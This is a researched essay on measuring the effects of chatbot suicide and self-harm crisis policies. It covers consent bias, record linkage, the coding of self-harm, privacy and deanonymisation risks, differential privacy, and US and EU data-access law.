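Most people who don't consent to linkage simply don't reply to the request. When ALSPAC's children reached adulthood, the study posted 12,385 of them forms asking for access to their health records. By the cut-off date, 24.4% had agreed, 3.0% had refused and 71.9% had not replied. A chatbot study that enrolled teenagers with their parents' permission would probably have to ask them again at 18, as ALSPAC did.

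Missing people distort the results most if their outcomes differ from those of the people included. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100,000 users under each policy. Ten percent of users who won't later harm themselves consent to having their records linked, compared with only 4% of those who will, perhaps because the latter are exhausted or distrust the company.

| | True rate | Consenting users who self-harm | All consenting users | Rate in the study |
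|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 1.0% | 40 | 9,940 | 0.40% |
| New policy prevents a fifth of cases | 0.8% | 32 | 9,952 | 0.32% |
| New policy has no effect but lowers consent among those who self-harm to 3% | 1.0% | 30 | 9,930 | 0.30% |

Under the old policy, the study reports a self-harm rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%, so it badly underestimates how many users self-harm. If the new policy prevents a fifth of cases and consent follows the same pattern, the study still gets the correct ratio of 0.80, because it misses the same share of cases in both groups. But it would estimate that the new policy prevents about 80 cases per 100,000 users, when the true number is 200.

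The last row shows a more dangerous bias, in which the policy annoys some of the people at highest risk and they ignore the invitation. The ratio is 0.75, so a policy that prevented nothing appears to have prevented a quarter of cases. Collecting consent before the policy changes avoids this bias, because nobody can react to the policy yet. If the company then assigns consenting users to the old or new policy at random, the two groups should be alike in everything except the policy.

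Even if users consent early, the result may not apply to everyone. Users who trust the company enough to share their medical records may also be more willing to follow its referrals. If the policy helps them and drives away those who distrust the company, a study of consenting users would find a real benefit that most users don't get.

Low consent also means that a study needs many more people. If 2% of flagged users needed hospital treatment, detecting a 10% fall in that rate would take about 140,000 people. With the consent pattern above, the rate among participants would be only 0.8%, so the study would need about 350,000 participants and have to invite 3.5 million flagged users. At OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% of users a week, flagging that many would take about three weeks if no user were flagged in more than one week.

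*The Bristol Self Harm Register (BSHR) dataset* (Mummé, Redaniel and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people who self-harm consent less often. It linked ALSPAC to a register of self-harm visits to Bristol hospitals. Of the 160 cohort members in the linked data, 43 (27%) had given full consent. That is close to the 24% Mars and colleagues recorded in the cohort as a whole, although consent may have risen in the meantime. The other 117 were included under an English legal provision that allows some use of health records without consent.

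That is reassuring about the average, but the consenting patients were unusual in other ways. Only 6 of the 59 men had consented, compared with 37 of the 101 women. The 43 who consented also accounted for 274 of the 437 visits, or more than six each, while the other 117 averaged 1.4. A study limited to consenting patients would have suggested that self-harm happens mostly to women who return to hospital repeatedly. If a chatbot policy worked better for women than for men, such a study would overstate its benefit.

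If researchers wait until a year after a policy change to invite users, everyone who died by suicide during that year will be missing from both groups, and the study will find no deaths from that period, whatever effect the policy had.

### Where the chat data come from

The company's account records are the most accurate source on who got which policy and when. They also hold the scores of users just below an alert threshold, which no other source has. But one person may have several accounts, or a family may share one, and only the company can provide the data.

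Researchers can obtain chat histories without the company's help, because most large chatbots let users download their conversations and donate them. For *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), Min, Chandra and colleagues recruited people through a paid survey site and asked for at least six months of conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They had 281 eligible participants, screened 203 for valid donations and used the histories of 22. The median donor had 364 sessions.

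Min and colleagues removed identifying details from the donated chat histories, used them to build simulated users, and inserted scripted crises into the simulated conversations. They did not link the donors to health records or observe what happened to them. Their method helps make tests more realistic, but 22 donors, or even 203, are far too few to study self-harm. Donors may also have deleted their most painful conversations, and a download may not show whether the app displayed a hotline banner.

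Researchers can instead recruit patients in a clinic, which already holds their health records, and ask for their online data. In the best-known attempt, *Linking social media and medical record data*, Padrez, Ungar and colleagues (2015) approached 5,256 adults in the emergency department of an American hospital. Of the 2,717 who used Facebook or Twitter, 1,432 agreed to take part, and 1,008 of those agreed to let researchers compare their posts with their medical records. The paper reports this last step as 71% consent, which counts only people who had already joined the study. Of all the Facebook and Twitter users approached, 37% shared their data.

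People who shared their data were 29 years old on average, compared with 32 for those who didn't, and were more likely to post every day and to have private insurance. The data included 1.4 million posts and tweets, and 7.5% of the Facebook posts were about health. People with a given diagnosis in their records used words related to it on Facebook more often than people without it. This shows that linked data can connect what people write to their illnesses, though the study didn't test whether anything on Facebook affected their health.

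The number of usable participants can fall further after consent. In *Social media language of healthcare super-utilizers*, a later study at the same university, 4,587 patients had shared their Facebook posts by the end of 2017, but the researchers kept only 1,830 after excluding posts not in English and people who had written fewer than 400 words. Joinson and colleagues could use only the 310 of their 623 linked Twitter users who had tweeted and completed a mental health questionnaire within the same two weeks. A chatbot study would likewise get little usable data from people who consent but use the app only twice a year.

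*Variability in Language used on Social Media prior to Hospital Visits*, from the same programme, reports that the researchers collected only participants' own posts and nothing from their friends. This rule is also worth copying, but a chatbot study can follow it only in part, since people in a crisis write about their parents and partners.

Clinics also have a higher share of people at high risk than the general public, so a study there needs fewer participants. But the results apply to people who already get care, and a chatbot's referral may matter most to those who don't. Recruiting in an emergency department also leaves out some of the most serious cases. The Facebook researchers excluded patients with severe trauma or other severe illness, which would rule out many people who had just survived a serious suicide attempt.

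National registers provide almost complete health and death data. In Denmark, hospitals and the death register identify every resident by the same personal number. If participants supplied that number, researchers could match their records exactly and follow them for years. Denmark's population of about six million is large enough for a study of hospital-treated self-harm, but so small that a study of deaths would be very slow.

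So far, researchers in Denmark have used health records without chat data. A group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, most often by reinforcing delusions. Six of the 38 cases mainly concerned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for example to cope with loneliness.

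Aarhus University's *New research* acknowledges that the findings don't prove that chatbots caused the harm. The cases are useful warnings, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The 126 patients are those who brought the subject up or whose clinician happened to ask and write it down. If half of the 54,000 patients had used a chatbot, a share assumed only for illustration, the notes would mention it for fewer than one user in 200. Mentions became more common over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. Researchers comparing such notes before and after a policy change could easily mistake this greater awareness for an increase in harm.

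South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project that will search anonymised records in London, much like the Danish search. The project will also review records of people with psychosis for signs that chatbot use preceded their symptoms. Like the Danish search, it can't show which crisis policy a patient's chatbot was using.

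In services such as ChatGPT Health, users connect their medical records to the chatbot, so the company already holds both the chats and the records, which removes most of the problem of matching them. But people who connect their records probably have more health problems than other users and trust the company more. The records may cover only some of the hospitals they have used, and are an unreliable source for a cause of death. TechTarget reported that OpenAI promises not to train models on ChatGPT Health conversations or sell users' data. Those promises don't give researchers permission to study suicide, so they would need separate consent, as well as a link to death records.

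### What counts as self-harm in a record

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes, and a coder may not know whether an injury was deliberate. Mars and colleagues counted admissions coded as intentional self-harm and those where the intent was unclear. They also included a group of accident codes, because earlier studies had found that hospitals use them for self-harm too. A broad definition like this captures more real cases but also more genuine accidents, which a crisis policy can't prevent and which dilute the ratio just as false matches do.

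Emergency departments are much worse at recording self-harm than wards are. In the ALSPAC data, almost everyone admitted for self-harm had come through an emergency department, yet 66% had no emergency record of self-harm. The gap would be tolerable if it stayed constant, but if emergency departments went from recording 34% of cases to 40%, self-harm would appear to rise by 18%. Recording can improve at any time, so researchers should check whether it changed when the policy did.

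Asking people about self-harm cannot fully replace linking their records. Mars and colleagues found that participants under-reported hospital-treated self-harm on questionnaires. Of those who said at 16 that they had ever harmed themselves, a third said at 18 that they never had. People who did not return the questionnaire at 16 were also more likely to have been admitted to hospital for self-harm than those who did (2.0% compared with 1.2%). These were only about 13 and 28 people, respectively, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits other research in which people who had attempted suicide were more likely to drop out of studies.

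*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) sets out a more careful definition for an American trial. It counts an injury if a clinician coded it as definitely or possibly self-inflicted, or if the same visit included a diagnosis of suicidal thoughts. Earlier researchers had read the full medical notes of patients who met these criteria and found that most had harmed themselves with suicidal intent. This check shows how many recorded cases are real, but finding missed cases would mean reading the notes of patients without these codes, which takes far longer because so few of them have self-harmed.

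Definitions also go out of date. Soon after the trial began, American hospitals switched to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, and the team had to review patients' notes again to check that the outcome still meant the same thing. If the codes changed during a before-and-after study of a chatbot policy, the estimate would mix the effect of the new codes with the effect of the policy.

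Patients may get care that the linked database doesn't cover. To deal with this, Simon and colleagues included only people insured by the participating health systems. Insurance claims recorded members' visits to outside hospitals, and the team stopped counting people when they left the plan. The Bristol register had no such safeguard. At 17, just over 82% of ALSPAC's participants lived where they might use a hospital the register covered, but by 27 only 70% did. In Bristol's data, a participant who moved to London and self-harmed there would look the same as one who hadn't self-harmed.

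Death records arrive late because a coroner or medical examiner may need months to decide on the cause, so recent periods look safer than they were. Suppose 10 users die by suicide every month, and researchers collect the records six months after a policy change. If the registry has only half of the deaths from the last three months, they will count 45 deaths since the change, compared with 60 in the six months before it. The policy will seem to have cut suicides by a quarter. Researchers can avoid this error by waiting until the registry is complete, or by comparing two groups over the same months if their deaths take equally long to register.

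### An online programme that seemed promising

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) shows how much records can add to clinical judgement. The trial tested two online programmes for adults who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on a routine questionnaire at one of four American health systems. In one programme, care managers messaged patients to check their risk and arrange follow-up. The other used videos and exercises to teach four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, such as mindfulness and paced breathing, and a coach sent encouragement. Both were simplified versions of more intensive treatments that had worked.

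A computer randomly assigned 18,882 patients to one of the programmes or to their usual care before anyone asked for consent. Patients had to agree only if they wanted to use the programme. The team then followed nearly all of them through health and death records, including those who never answered the invitation, so there was almost no risk of consent bias.

Over 18 months, 3.9% of people offered skills training had a recorded episode of self-harm, compared with 3.1% of those in usual care, according to a summary from the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Simon and colleagues estimate that the offer raised the rate of self-harm by 29%, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 2% to 64%. Care management made no clear difference.

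The evidence that the training caused harm is fairly good but not overwhelming. The interval only just excludes zero, and it includes zero when self-harm is defined more broadly. Patients in touch with a coach may also have been more likely to have their self-harm recorded, but that would hardly affect episodes leading to hospital admission or death. These were 34% more common with the training, although there were too few to rule out chance. The trial gives no evidence that the training prevented self-harm, although most clinicians reading its lessons would have expected it to, and a chatbot that taught the same skills might well score highly on a rubric.

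Only 39% of those offered the training took an active part, and the Duke summary shows that studying them alone would have been misleading. In both programmes, the risk of self-harm was lowest among patients who declined the offer, highest among those who started but gave up within three months, and in between among those who took part for longer. Without random assignment, a researcher using the same records could have compared people who persisted with people who dropped out and concluded that the training worked. Another could have compared dropouts with people who declined and concluded that the training was far more harmful than the trial found.

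Linking accounts to health and death records provides data on outcomes but doesn't remove confounding. Even if OpenAI could match every ChatGPT account to a perfect register of hospital visits and deaths, people who had named a trusted contact would still differ from people who had not in other ways that affect those outcomes. Researchers would still need a lottery, a staggered rollout or an alert threshold to estimate how much of the difference in outcomes was due to the policy.

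## Privacy, consent and who controls the data

Record linkage puts three sensitive records about one person into the same file: the detector's flag, the conversation and the hospital record. The flag is an inferred diagnosis that may be wrong and that the person may never have seen. The conversation is free text, often about parents, partners and friends who haven't consented to its use. The hospital record adds a medical history. An employer or an abusive former partner could do more damage with the joined file than with any one part of it.

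### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose a 17-year-old girl in a town of 8,000 people tells a chatbot that she has thought about suicide since she came out of hospital in March. She adds that she can't talk to her father, who runs the town's only pharmacy. Even if the company deleted her name, neighbours who read the conversation would recognise her, because only one of the roughly 50 girls her age in the town has that father. They would also learn what she wrote about him.

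Identifying a stranger from an anonymous profile used to take hours of detective work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that language models with web search can do it for $1 to $4 per person. One test used 33 interviews in which scientists described their past research, which Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had partly redacted and published. Scientists are easy to identify because their papers are public, and the model named 9 of them correctly, as far as the researchers could judge by hand.

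Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of whom weren't scientists, and could verify a match for only 3.4%. That is probably closer to the risk an ordinary chatbot user faces from strangers. They also tested redaction on artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. They masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of transcripts whose subjects models could already identify. At least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the sample.

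People's earlier chats can also be used to identify them. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), researchers tried to match real, anonymous conversations with OpenAI's models to users whose earlier conversations they already had. They correctly matched at least one conversation for up to about 10% of those users, at a setting that also wrongly matched 10% of people who weren't in their records. An attacker therefore couldn't trust any single match. But software that rewrites messages to disguise the writer barely reduced the success rate.

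In a linkage study, the chatbot company could identify people much more easily than an outsider, because it has the original conversations and can search for the exact words. Even without the text, the dates of three flags would usually single out one account. If researchers sent the company a file of flag dates and hospital visits, it could work out which of its users had been in hospital. The company should therefore receive only the study's results.

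### What the safeguards cost

Inside a secure environment, researchers can't search the web for clues, but they may still recognise someone. A language model running there might too. Three models that anyone can download identified between 15% and 28% of Wen and Li's artificial interviews without searching the web. The best protection is to leave the conversations out unless the research question needs them. Secure environments also slow research down, and anyone who wants to check a result has to apply for access.

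Publishing only totals avoids most of these risks, but a reader can sometimes learn about one person by subtracting one table from another. If one table shows 12 deaths among a county's users and another shows 11 among its adult users, the reader can tell that one minor died. Publishing only totals also prevents other researchers from adjusting for anything the tables leave out.

Differential privacy adds random noise to published numbers, so that nobody can tell from them whether a particular person is in the data. A procedure M provides it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of results S,

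P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, adding one person changes the chance of any result by at most about a tenth. For a count of people, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 when ε = 0.1. The noise in the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 20. The counts below are invented.

| | Old policy | New policy | Difference | Typical error from chance | Typical error from the noise |
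|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths by suicide | 40 | 20 | −20 | 8 | 20 |
| People who called a helpline | 5,000 | 6,000 | +1,000 | 105 | 20 |

The new policy halves the number of deaths. The study would detect this fall without the noise, but the noise makes the typical error at least as large as the fall. The same noise hardly affects the results for helpline callers.

At ε = 1, the noise on the difference is only about 2, but one person's presence can change the chance of a result by a factor of up to 2.7. The values of ε for overlapping tables add up, so ten such tables at ε = 0.1 together protect people only as much as one table at ε = 1. Researchers studying deaths should therefore analyse exact records inside the secure environment and publish very few totals.

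### Where American health-privacy law stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main American health-privacy law, binds health insurers, most health-care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public is normally none of these, so HIPAA doesn't protect what a suicidal person types into ChatGPT, even though it protects the same words when said to a doctor.

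In a linkage study, HIPAA covers the records that come from the hospital. A hospital can release records to researchers if the patient authorises it or a review board waives that requirement. It can also release them after removing 18 kinds of identifier, but these include every date more precise than a year, which researchers would need to study a rollout that began in May. They could instead ask for what HIPAA calls a limited data set, which keeps dates but requires a signed agreement on how they will use the data.

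Some states protect data that HIPAA doesn't. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson explains that an algorithm's conclusion about a person's mental state counts as protected health data under laws such as Washington State's My Health My Data Act. That act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a service needs, and separate consent to share it, though it exempts some formal research.

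The state chatbot laws push companies in the opposite direction, and several require "evidence-based" methods for detecting suicidal thoughts. Hanson argues that to comply, a company has to analyse conversations closely and keep sensitive data, which conflicts with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping as little data as possible. Oregon's law also covers intent to self-harm, which a company can often only infer. If users can withdraw consent, as under Vermont's H 814, developers may lose data on the people it is most important to detect.

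A study of outcomes makes this conflict worse in one way, because it needs data on people the detector didn't flag, and a cautious company would delete that data first. But such a study rarely needs the text of conversations, so the company could score each conversation with a frozen detector and then delete the text on its normal schedule. Developers who want to improve the detector do need the text, so they should have to ask for it separately.

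### European law and Article 40

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers health data from chatbot conversations. It treats health data as a special category that anyone may use only on certain grounds. These include explicit consent and, where EU or national law provides for it with safeguards, scientific research.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could also force companies to share data. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society or test whether a company's measures against those risks work. A national regulator vets the researchers first. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and, according to European Commission guidance (2025), make their results public free of charge.

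*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including changelogs, records of what individual users saw, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a feature on different users. A researcher with all three could reconstruct a rollout. The regulation also lists public interest, legitimate interests and research as the GDPR grounds that regulators should check for, so a vetted researcher might not need each user's consent. Regulators can require a secure environment, and a company can't refuse a request just because the data are commercially valuable.

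It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties apply from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search are only part of its audience, and that ordinary chat doesn't necessarily search the web. They think chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't decided whether it does.

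Research on crisis policies depends heavily on whether the designation covers more than ChatGPT's search function, because a person describing suicidal thoughts is usually not searching the web. The Commission's description gives some reason to hope that it does. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and reports that it will be able to investigate related systems where applicable. Services with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU fall below the threshold, which probably leaves out many companion apps.

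Researchers can't get hospital records through Article 40. From 2029 another EU law, the European Health Data Space, will let them apply to use health data in secure environments, excluding data from patients who have opted out. Linking those data to chat accounts would still need a separate legal basis.

### Crises, teenagers and the dead

A person in crisis may agree to anything that lets the conversation continue. In January 2022 Politico reported that Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had founded to sell customer-service software. Texters had agreed to terms that allowed it, but Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days after a public outcry. Researchers should ask for consent when people are calm, and confirm it later with anyone who signed up shortly before or after a flag.

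Parents normally also have to agree to a teenager's taking part in research, but asking them can reveal that their child confides in a chatbot. The company should therefore invite every family with a linked account, whether or not the detector has flagged the child. This still leaves out teenagers who have hidden their account or whose parents are the cause of their distress. American research rules let a review board waive parental permission when requiring it wouldn't protect the child, as with neglected or abused children. A waiver is easier to justify for a study that uses only dates than for one that uses the messages themselves.

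Legal protection for dead people's data varies. The GDPR doesn't cover it, though EU countries can add their own rules. In the US, HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, but the federal rules on research ethics apply only to living people. A study of suicide can't leave out those who died, but their conversations may contain things they never wanted their families to know. Relatives may also be suing the chatbot company over the same conversations. Using only the date of death and the policy version, without the conversations, would avoid most of the harm from exposing them.

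A researcher who reads a message sent last night by someone planning to die today should try to get that person help. In a linkage study, the researcher normally sees the data months later and doesn't know who wrote it, so the consent form should say plainly that nobody is watching for emergencies. A study that surveys suicidal teenagers several times a day, as Zuromski and colleagues propose, does need clinicians who can respond within minutes.

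Responding to participants at risk also changes what the study measures. Suppose 100 people would harm themselves under the old policy and 80 under the new one. If the study's clinicians prevent half of the cases in both groups, the numbers fall to 50 and 40, and the policy seems to prevent 10 cases instead of 20. Preventing harm is worth this distortion, but researchers should report how often clinicians stepped in.

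### Studying a rollout without asking everyone

The best argument for studying users without their individual consent is that companies already change their crisis policies without it, so a study adds only measurement. Users who agree to take part also may not represent the rest, because they often differ from those who would refuse. American rules let a review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights. Simon and colleagues' trial, which randomised patients before asking for consent, found a harm that a study of volunteers might have missed.

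The argument against linking records without consent is that chatbot users haven't agreed to let anyone look up whether they later went to hospital, which is a bigger intrusion than changing the chatbot's replies. Companies have also abused their freedom to experiment on users before. For a week in 2012 Facebook showed about 689,000 users fewer cheerful or fewer gloomy posts to see whether their own posts changed. When the results came out in 2014, many people were outraged, although the effects were tiny. Two of the researchers had worked on the study at Cornell University, which said its review board hadn't needed to approve it because Facebook had run the experiment. US federal ethics rules mainly apply to federally funded research, so a company's own trial may never go before a review board.

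Both arguments have force, and the right choice between them depends on how much the study reveals about individuals. Regional totals of hospital visits reveal almost nothing, so researchers shouldn't need consent to compare them with release dates. For linked records without conversation text, an independent board could reasonably accept a clear notice to all users and an easy way to opt out. Researchers should need people's permission to read their conversations.

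### What monitoring does to disclosure

People who know that someone may read their conversations may say less or leave, and the study then measures a different population from the one intended. In October 2014 Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, released an app that scanned people's tweets without asking them and emailed a user when someone they followed seemed distressed. Some people said they would stop tweeting about their mental health, and the charity suspended the app within about ten days. Their protests don't show how many people stopped, but fear of other people's judgement was one reason Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had turned to chatbots.

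Users also have a legal reason to hold back. Pham and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over people's most sensitive chats. American researchers can get a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifying study records from most court demands, but it doesn't cover the company's own logs.

If users under both policies get the same notice, the comparison can still be fair, though it shows only how the policy works on people who know about the study. If the notice is part of the new policy, as in Trusted Contact, its effect is mixed with those of the policy's other changes. A company could measure the effect of a study notice by sending it to a random half of users a month before the policy changes. If 3% fewer people in that half than in the other mention suicidal thoughts that month, and the difference is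 too large to be chance, the notice has made some of them hold back or leave. Researchers could then try a clearer or less alarming notice before the study begins.

### Who holds the rollout log

Everything so far assumes that the company will cooperate. Only the company knows which accounts had which policy on which day, and it can publish a good result and say nothing about a bad one. If a company checks 20 unrelated outcomes of a policy that does nothing, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant improvement.

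Lawsuits give companies more reason to avoid studying their own crisis policies. If a study finds that a policy raised self-harm, lawyers will use it against the company, which can avoid that risk by never running the study. In November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death cases, according to JCOTS, and California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue under their chatbot laws. JCOTS concludes from the experience with social media that companies' voluntary commitments have been largely ineffective at addressing harm, and it recommends that legislators mandate transparency.

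Researchers who can't get company data have turned to donated conversations. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* that the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusions linked to chatbots, and that researchers have analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Such logs can show how a conversation goes wrong but not how often, because people submit them after something bad has happened.

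Negotiated access works better when the terms are public. Transluce published a template of the agreements it signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a statement about its independence, and a privacy-preserving dataset on real users' conversations. But companies can end voluntary access at any time. Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou is also the lead author of a report for a British taskforce, which concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

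Preregistration means publishing the outcome measures and the analysis plan before seeing the results, which makes selective reporting easy to spot. Academics who worked with Meta to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election preregistered their work, and Meta had no right to block their findings. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study, which may have altered the version used as the comparison. Outside researchers can't account for such changes in their analysis plan if they don't know about them.

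An independent custodian, such as a university or health agency, could receive the release log on the day of each change, before anyone knew the outcomes, so the company couldn't revise it afterwards. The custodian would also need to check the log against other sources. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given researchers left out about half of its American users. An outside researcher had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published. Screenshots from a sample of users would provide a similar check on a chatbot company.

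Mandated access would cover companies that refuse to cooperate, but it has started slowly. In May, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests under Article 40(4) but none had yet obtained data. By September, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was using such access to study Google's AI search summaries. Ireland's regulator, which helps supervise ChatGPT, had not yet used its power to order a company to share data when the law firm Matheson wrote *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

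A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a platform. It is of little use for studying private conversations, but its enforcement against X shows how long a company can resist. The rule took effect in 2023 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access. The Commission did not accept X's promises to improve until July 2026, and Samuel (2026, *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*) doubts that they will last. A chatbot company could replace its crisis policy many times during a dispute that long. Unless a law also makes companies keep their release logs and detector scores,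 the data may be gone by the time researchers win access.
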